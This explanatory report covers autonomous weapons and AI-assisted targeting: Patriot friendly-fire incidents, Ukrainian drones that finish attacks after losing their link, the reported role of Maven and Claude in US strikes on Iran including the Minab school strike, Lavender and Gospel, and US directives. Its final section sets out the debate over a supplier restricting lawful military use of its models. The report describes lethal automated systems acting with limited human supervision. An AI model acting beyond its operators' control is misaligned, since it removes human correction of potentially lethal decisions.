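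In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should also cover software that chooses targets and sends other weapons to attack them.

### An air-defence engagement, step by step

The American Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of experience with the system as an Army psychologist. In his account, radar first detects an object, and software classifies it. The battery also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The next step is to compare the result with the rules for firing.

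In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, so it is an advisory system. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised system. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

In a hypothetical case, a ballistic missile approaches at 1 km per second. Radar detects it 60 km away, and the battery must hit it before it comes within 10 km, which leaves at most 50 seconds.

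| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Detect the object and work out its path | 8 |
| Classify it and send the IFF query | 5 |
| Compare it with the firing rules and decide | 27 |
| Interceptor flies 10 km to the target | 10 |

If nine missiles arrive together, the crew has three seconds for each decision.

### Why batteries and ships have automatic modes

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to control each step. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, but Hawley writes that the Army came home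 trusting the automatic mode too much.

Ships have a similar problem because radar can't see far beyond the horizon. The distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can first detect a low-flying missile is roughly

4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 metres up can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27 km away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in about 90 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in 30. The US Navy has therefore used the Phalanx gun since 1980, which can search for, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons from its special senior review when they defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks and fire at objects, not people.

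### The Tornado that looked like a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes several failures that together led a Patriot battery to shoot down the jet. The battery's programmed description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado matched that description as it started to descend. The jet didn't answer the IFF query, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't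 show. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the jet was destroyed three minutes after it was classified.

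US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew launched the missile themselves, but almost all their information came from the software and the failed IFF query.

### The order that shot down an F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode, so a battery could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

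On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare them, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

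An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the evidence against the track looked clear only in hindsight. The safeguard was also badly designed, because a routine order to get ready had become an order to fire.

### What the reviews recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the war and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot probably destroyed all nine missiles, and none caused damage or deaths. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, which was one for every 20,500 flights but 18% of its 11 engagements. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles, the same two errors would have made up about 2% of its engagements. The largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war almost everything in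 the sky was friendly.

The board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the IFF system and improving the links between air defences. Training exercises had already exposed the IFF problem. Tests had also shown that Patriot misclassified objects (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*), but developers did not fully fix this and crews' training did not cover it. The Army's own board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

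Giving operators more control helps only if they have the skill and information to disagree with the software. A general described the operators' job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can supervise such a system reliably. He also accepts that a massed attack could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. A sensible compromise would be to use automatic mode only when many missiles are likely and few friendly aircraft are nearby.

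After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than crews have to stop a ballistic missile. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the war didn't show whether the rule would have let one through. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. By then the Army had taught crews to question the software's classifications, but Hawley reports that the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests of new versions.

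### Drones that finish an attack without a radio link

In Ukraine, jamming is a major reason for giving weapons more autonomy. A pilot steers an attack drone by radio, and the link often fails near the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that machine vision lets the drone store an image of the target and follow it even if it moves. In August 2026 an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment said that drones could complete an attack after losing their link, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

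DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) describes a module called TFL-1 that steers a drone for the last 500 metres after a pilot has chosen the target. Its maker claims it multiplies the success rate by two to five and adds 10% to 20% to the drone's cost. Even if it only doubled the success rate and added 20% to the cost, each successful strike would cost 40% less, which is a strong incentive to buy it.

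Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the US definition, because a person selected the target. But at 90 km/h, it takes 20 seconds to fly the last 500 metres. If the link is down and a civilian approaches the target during that time, the pilot cannot call off the attack.

Other software comes closer to selecting targets. In The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, a drone operator called Mex says his drone's model recognises cars, trucks and motorcycles. He can set an approximate point several kilometres away, and the drone homes in once its camera finds the target. If the drone would attack any truck near that point, the operator has chosen only a place and a type of vehicle, and the weapon would be autonomous under the US definition.

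### Have drones chosen their own targets?

Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, Just Security notes. A radar's transmissions reveal its location. Identifying a military vehicle or a soldier in a camera image is much harder, and the evidence that drones have done so in combat is weaker.

A 2021 UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones may have attacked retreating forces in Libya without a link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a report that ten drones cut their communications in a test around mid-2024, searched for targets and struck without human input in the final decision. If confirmed, it would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal weapons against people in combat.

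Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can reportedly select targets with AI. CSIS considers it the closest any country has come to full autonomy and states that nobody has fielded a fully autonomous system, although the same paper later says Russia is already fielding them. On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She reports that some Russian designs can also select targets, but that does not establish that the drones over Kyiv did so. Investigators can learn from wreckage what a drone was able to do, but often not whether a person chose its target.

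Some developers are cautious about adding more autonomy. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes TFL-1, told the Kyiv Independent that a one-off demonstration of full autonomy is feasible but mass deployment is "nowhere in sight". Developers told The Gaze that weather, visibility and electronic interference affect how their software behaves. According to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the Ukrainian company DevDroid makes machine guns that automatically detect and track people but does not offer automatic firing because of the risk to friendly troops. The company could switch the feature on but is waiting for more experience from the front.

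How accurately a drone chooses targets depends as much on where it searches as on the quality of its software. Suppose it recognises 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 5% of civilian ones for military. On a front-line road where half the vehicles are military, about 95% of its targets would be correct. In a city where 2% are military, only 27% would be. This supports the Kyiv Independent's judgment that Ukraine won't soon let long-range drones, which fly over Russian cities, choose their own targets. But battlefield pressure could overcome such caution. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on a battlefield within a few years.

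### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Nuclear early-warning systems also classify what sensors detect, but they warn people instead of firing. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that looked for the heat of missile exhausts reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, since American land-based missiles would take about half an hour to arrive.

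Petrov doubted the warning for several reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to hit back. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars, which can detect missiles only after they rise above the horizon, did not confirm the launches. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had been only about 50% sure. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

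Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported the attack as real. His reasoning depended on the false attack being small. In November 1979, a training program that simulated a massive Soviet attack ran by mistake on the live computers of the North American air defence command. The number of missiles would have made that warning more convincing. Officers discovered the error when they checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles.

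### Promises to keep people in control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not join either statement.

The 2022 promise is broader, because "informing" a decision includes the kind of judgment that Petrov made. A country could keep the 2024 promise while letting software alone decide which warnings reach its president. Both are political commitments without inspections, and an outsider would struggle to learn how much of a secret warning system is automatic.

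### When a false alarm can't be undone

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a warning system detects every attack but raises a false alarm once a decade. It averages 0.1 false alarms and 0.001 true ones a year, so about 1% of its warnings are correct. The system could raise only one false alarm per 1,000 years for even half of its warnings to be correct. No country could prove such reliability by testing, since even 50 years without a false alarm would be weak evidence.

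A grid operator can reconnect a line after a false alarm, and an exchange can cancel a trade, but a nuclear launch would kill people in the country it hit and probably provoke a real attack. By the threshold rule, launching on a warning that is 1% likely to be correct makes sense only if failing to launch during a real attack is about 100 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. That ratio is very hard to defend, because a retaliatory launch doesn't stop the missiles already on their way.

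A country that waits can lose its ability to retaliate if the attack destroys its missiles on the ground. Missile submarines hidden at sea reduce that risk. A government that knows its submarines would survive can wait for radar confirmation, or even for the first explosion, before deciding whether to retaliate.

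## Software that proposes military targets

Armies also use software to propose places and people for officers to consider attacking. Each proposal is called a target nomination. The software is advisory because a commander has to approve the strike. Years can pass between a site's first appearance in a military database and an attack on it, so people have far longer to catch a mistake than a Patriot crew does.

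### From sensor to strike

The Maven Smart System began in 2017 as a project to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. In February 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven had helped identify targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, says this was the US military's first such statement about individual strikes.

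The current version, built by the software company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, commanders used to consult eight or nine systems, but now an officer can identify a target, see which unit is best placed to strike it, and choose the weapons by clicking on a screen (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, an average of about 340 a day.

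The military's AI mostly helps identify targets that move or are not yet known, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A naval base stays in one place, and analysts have usually recorded it years earlier. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the main database of such sites and assigns an agency to keep each entry up to date.

A fixed site then goes through roughly the stages below. Former officials described most of them in two newspaper investigations. The Philadelphia Inquirer carries the Washington Post's investigation as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), and The Decoder summarises the Los Angeles Times's in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

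| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Record | An analyst enters the site in the database and labels its function |
| Nomination | Analysts or Maven propose the site, with coordinates and a priority |
| Vetting (optional) | Intelligence staff check that the information is accurate |
| Legal review | Military lawyers judge whether the site is a lawful target |
| Civilian-harm check | Staff consult a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected places, and specialists may assess the danger to civilians |
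| Approval | A commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves the strike |
| Assessment | Analysts and software judge the damage, and Maven can produce a new list |

### What Claude did in Maven

Anthropic's language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Sources disagree about whether it suggested targets in Iran.

The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven, which runs partly on Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to find points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven suggests the targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concludes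 that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing them.

Part of the disagreement may be about words. Suppose an officer asks for every missile site near the Strait of Hormuz, and Claude retrieves 60 entries and ranks them. Analysts had already recorded all 60, so Claude has created no targets, but its ranking affects which sites officers examine first and perhaps which ones they strike on the first day. A log of the officers' requests and Claude's answers would show how much influence Claude had. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post, and the Pentagon has been replacing Claude because of its dispute with Anthropic.

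### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images analysed by The New York Times show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. Watchtowers near the building were gone. The school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, blue and pink walls, and its own website.

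These changes are on the public record, but most of what is known about the American side comes from anonymous officials, some of whom described an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released.

By their account, the DIA's entry still labelled the building a military target. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

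The Decoder reports that the images used for the strike were seven years old. Their age can't be the whole explanation, because a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017 and should also have appeared in images from 2019. Someone also had to look for signs of a school, and had little reason to when the building was labelled as military.

Staff added hundreds of sites to the target list in the weeks before the war. It is unclear whether the school was one of them, though a former senior official told the Post he would be surprised if it had not been listed already. The sources also disagree about what officers thought they were attacking. One said the military had identified the building as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

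Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from the DIA's data. When such data is old, officers are expected to check it against newer satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March investigators did not yet know why nobody had made that check. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

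Legal review and the commander's approval could do little about a wrong label. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility will probably find it a lawful target, and a commander who reads the same entry has little reason to object. If five reviewers each have an 80% chance of noticing an error and use separate evidence, all five will miss about one error in 3,000. But if they all read the same wrong entry, they may all miss the error. It is not publicly known who approved the strike.

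### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

A no-strike list is a separate record of places that forces must not attack, so a good one might still have saved the school. According to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), the Pentagon hired about 166 people, starting in 2022, to reduce civilian harm. Some worked at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose tasks included updating the list.

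Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the centre sharply, and the updating stopped. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, describes the effect in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. He is one of the few people to speak about these failures under his own name, and ProPublica reports that he was forced out in the cuts. Bryant says staff already knew the list was out of date when he worked at the Pentagon, so the problem predates the cuts.

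An up-to-date list would have helped only if someone had added the school. The people who developed targets did not hear about the analyst's 2019 discovery, so the staff who kept the list might not have heard about it either.

### The strike and the number of dead

On a school day in Iran, teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when the first missile hit. A teacher who survived said the second followed less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026). It struck an area where some of the children had taken shelter.

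A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars identified the victims by name, reached the same figures, and found that none of the children was older than 13. Other accounts of the UN report differ slightly. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives at least 178 deaths in Minab, including 22 killed in a second strike, which implies 156 at the school.

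The prosecutor of Minab County also counted 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Earlier Iranian figures ranged from 168 to more than 175. An Iranian official said that about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first, which may explain why those counts were higher.

YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that the UN mission found the school was the intended point of impact, not hit by a stray missile. This fits the account of a wrong database entry, since an accurate missile hits whatever is at its coordinates. The finding does not establish that anyone involved knew the building was a school.

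The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House rejected the report. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike broke the laws of war even if nobody meant to hit a school, because the military failed to take all feasible precautions.

### An inquiry that remained unpublished

By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found that US forces were responsible for the strike on a school in Iran. President Trump still said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us," according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In July, more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military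 had also delayed a related intelligence review.

As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had still not published the inquiry. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

### Bad records or too much trust in Maven?

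In March, officials told The New York Times that they saw the mistake as a common human error in wartime and that new technology probably did not cause it. Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who compiled the target lists. They argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school.

An earlier bombing suggests that the military could have made this error without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

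Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation gives Maven a larger role. According to EconoTimes' summary, people involved in the internal review said that Maven used the outdated record and included the school among its recommended sites for the first day. Some staff at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to the staff cuts.

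The headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) goes too far, since the article itself also lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the attack, which is consistent with retired general David Petraeus's belief that a person made the final decision.

The two explanations are compatible. People had left an error in the record long before Maven used it, and trust in Maven may help explain why nobody caught it afterwards. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on the second point because its sources had seen the review develop, whereas the officials quoted in March spoke less than two weeks after the strike. But all of these sources were anonymous, and people inside an inquiry can have reasons to shift blame onto software or another office.

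Crootof argues that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was deeply flawed, with or without AI. She thinks bad data in a target-selection system probably led to the strike, and warns that AI spreads such errors faster and makes people more confident in them. Her explanation seems the most convincing reading of the evidence so far.

It is harder to say whether the school would have been hit without Maven. A slower process might have listed the same entry, but it might also have produced a shorter list for the first day and left more time for each site. The inquiry could help by stating when the building first became a target, who reviewed it and how long they spent.

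### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Minab record was wrong because people had not updated it. Israel reportedly used Lavender in Gaza to estimate how closely each person resembled known militants, so the system could mark an innocent man even if every fact about him was current, and connecting databases would not prevent that error.

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender and reported that a check of a sample had found the software correct about 90% of the time. At that rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people reportedly on its list. The officers mainly checked that the target was a man, which would not protect a man whom Lavender had confused with someone else.

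Gospel reportedly recommends buildings rather than people as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where analysts used to find about 50 a year. Press reports link this figure to Gospel. At that rate, one day's output would equal two years of the earlier work, and a review staff of the same size could not examine each target as closely as before.

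The Israeli military calls Lavender a database and denies using AI to identify militants. The officers' accounts are anonymous, as is most of the evidence about Minab.

Five people told the Post that both militaries also use Maven, although Israel says it had no role in the Minab strike.

### Could targeting software save civilians?

Better software might reduce the civilian harm caused by mistaken identity. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools for this purpose.

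Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. Suppose 20 of 13,000 proposed targets are really schools, hospitals or other protected places. A check that flags 90% of these and 2% of the rest would catch 18 protected places, miss two, and flag about 260 other sites. Over 38 days, analysts would have about seven sites a day to review. Nearly all would be false alarms, but reviewing them would be a small burden compared with the harm of bombing a school.

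A person would have to make the final judgement on each flagged site. If the software removed flagged sites automatically, an enemy could protect a barracks by labelling it as a school on a public map.

There is little evidence that targeting software has reduced civilian deaths. Albergotti suggests that it may prove safer overall, as self-driving cars have, but gives no figures for air strikes. A useful test would compare civilian deaths per strike with and without the software, in similar places and against similar targets. The study that Crootof cites found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This suggests that armies can take more care to protect civilians without becoming less effective, but it does not show that software helps them do so.

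Albergotti also notes that automation makes more strikes possible. Suppose an older process hits the wrong building once in 500 strikes, and new software halves that rate. If the army also goes from 2,000 strikes to 13,000, it hits 13 wrong buildings instead of 4. Whether civilians benefit therefore depends on how much of the time saved goes into checking targets and how much into finding more.

Checking also requires trained people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a dying career during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do the work.

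## Rules on autonomous weapons and AI targeting

The laws of war apply to every attack, whether a soldier, a sensor or a language model helped choose the target. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so governments rely on these general laws and on their own policies.

### What the law requires of any attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its most basic rules as binding on every country.

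The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. If attackers doubt whether a school or house has a military use, under the treaty they must treat it as civilian. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian.

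Suppose a commander wants to hit an ammunition truck and estimates a 10% chance that four civilians are sheltering behind it. On average, the strike would kill 0.4 civilians. The law sets no number of civilian deaths that destroying the truck would justify, so the commander has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive. Even if it isn't, the commander must keep watching for ten more minutes if that would cut the chance to 1% without letting the truck escape. Software might estimate these probabilities, but there is no agreed unit for comparing deaths with military advantage.

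An attack is hardest to cancel when a drone has lost its radio link. Unless the drone's software can recognise a civilian who has just arrived, the commander can take precautions only before launch, by limiting where and for how long the drone may search.

The treaty also requires countries to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each country reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. Such a review suits a rifle, which stays the same for decades, better than a learned model, which can change with every update. The model may also make more mistakes in a city than in the desert where engineers tested it. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, call it a familiar point that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do.

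### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither the original 2012 version nor the 2023 version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it a "flexible term" because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons and situations. A gun firing at missiles over an empty sea arguably needs less human attention per shot than a drone searching a town. Commanders can also exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. US policy therefore does not ban fully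 autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

More concretely, the Department of Defense directive requires testers to try each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, but the directive doesn't specify how many unintended attacks a successful mission could justify.

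### Senior review and its exceptions

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials at two points, before formal development and before the military can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

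Before development, reviewers check that a weapon's design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before use, they check the test results and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

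| Weapon or software | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a ship an operator selected | No, it is semi-autonomous |
| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | No, the directive exempts it |
| A device that finds enemy radars and jams them | No, if it uses only non-lethal force that strikes nothing physically |
| A drone that attacks any truck in a given area | Yes |
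| Software that ranks possible targets for an officer | No |

A drone can count as semi-autonomous even if its software could do more, because the classification depends heavily on how the military intends to use it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. Commanders need approval before using such a drone autonomously, but an outsider would struggle to tell if they did so without it.

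The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", when testers have the least time to find faults.

Little is known about how the review works in practice. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, reported that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the review, and cited this as proof that it was rigorous. Developers may instead have designed their weapons to fit the exceptions. Just Security knows of no reports that the United States is using fully autonomous weapons offensively, but also of no direct official denial.

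According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive and to notify Congress of any waiver. The Pentagon must also report to the committees every year until 2029 on autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, though the public may never see these reports.

### Why targeting software is mostly outside the directive

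The directive applies only to weapons. Maven proposes targets, and a separate missile or aircraft strikes them. Even if the Pentagon treated Maven as part of a weapon, Maven would count as semi-autonomous, because that category includes software that points out possible targets to operators or ranks the ones they have selected. It would then need testing and trained operators, but not senior review. The directive therefore offered little protection against an error like the one at Minab, which began with an outdated record.

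Even the wider definition CSIS proposes would exclude a program that can only draw up a list for an officer, however little time the officer spends on the list.

If senior review were extended to all targeting software, senior officials could not properly examine every version of a program that changes each week. A more practical rule would require the military to measure how often the software proposes protected sites as targets, repeat the test after major updates, and record each proposal and the data behind it.

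### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the directive annually after that. The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and makes commanders responsible for using them lawfully.

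The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the deadline, though it may have finished one without releasing it. Nobody outside the government can therefore tell whether the new version will keep the senior review or whether it will cover targeting software.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), Ruben Gallego warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He added that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into such an attack to make an ally close its bases to American forces. He also asked what safeguards would apply to AI targeting recommendations.

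Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that don't hit their own side, but that interest is not always enough. The Army took Patriot to Iraq in 2003 even though tests had shown that it misclassified objects.

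The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a nominee for commander is due by 7 January and that the command should start operating by 1 October 2027.

### The Senate's proposed rules for 2027

Congress could put limits into law that a defense secretary cannot waive alone. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes its main provisions:

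- Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control.
- Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.
- The senior review becomes a legal requirement, with set criteria for testing.
- The Pentagon must keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. It still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

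According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment. That would extend the principle to targeting software. The bill still doesn't define "appropriate", so an officer who approved a target after a few seconds might comply. The records would be more useful, because investigators could see what the software proposed and why.

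The bill assigns the testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would leave it more discretion. In the summer Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate rules would reach final passage. On 30 November the leaders of the Autonomous Warfare Command project were still preparing in case Congress did not pass legislation for the command. They wrote that Hegseth could then delegate the powers he already has.

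### Should a supplier set limits on military AI?

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Liang describes the actions against the company as unprecedented.

The government's case rests on democratic control, because voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but have no say over a company's chief executive. A supplier that objected to an operation halfway through could also leave troops without software they depended on. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military needs. CSIS similarly argues that a private company should no more own the software that directs drones than it should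 own the nuclear arsenal. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that even the best models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. A developer may know more than its customer about how a model fails. The promise to stay within the law offers limited protection, because American policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons and a use can be lawful even if the model is not good enough for it.

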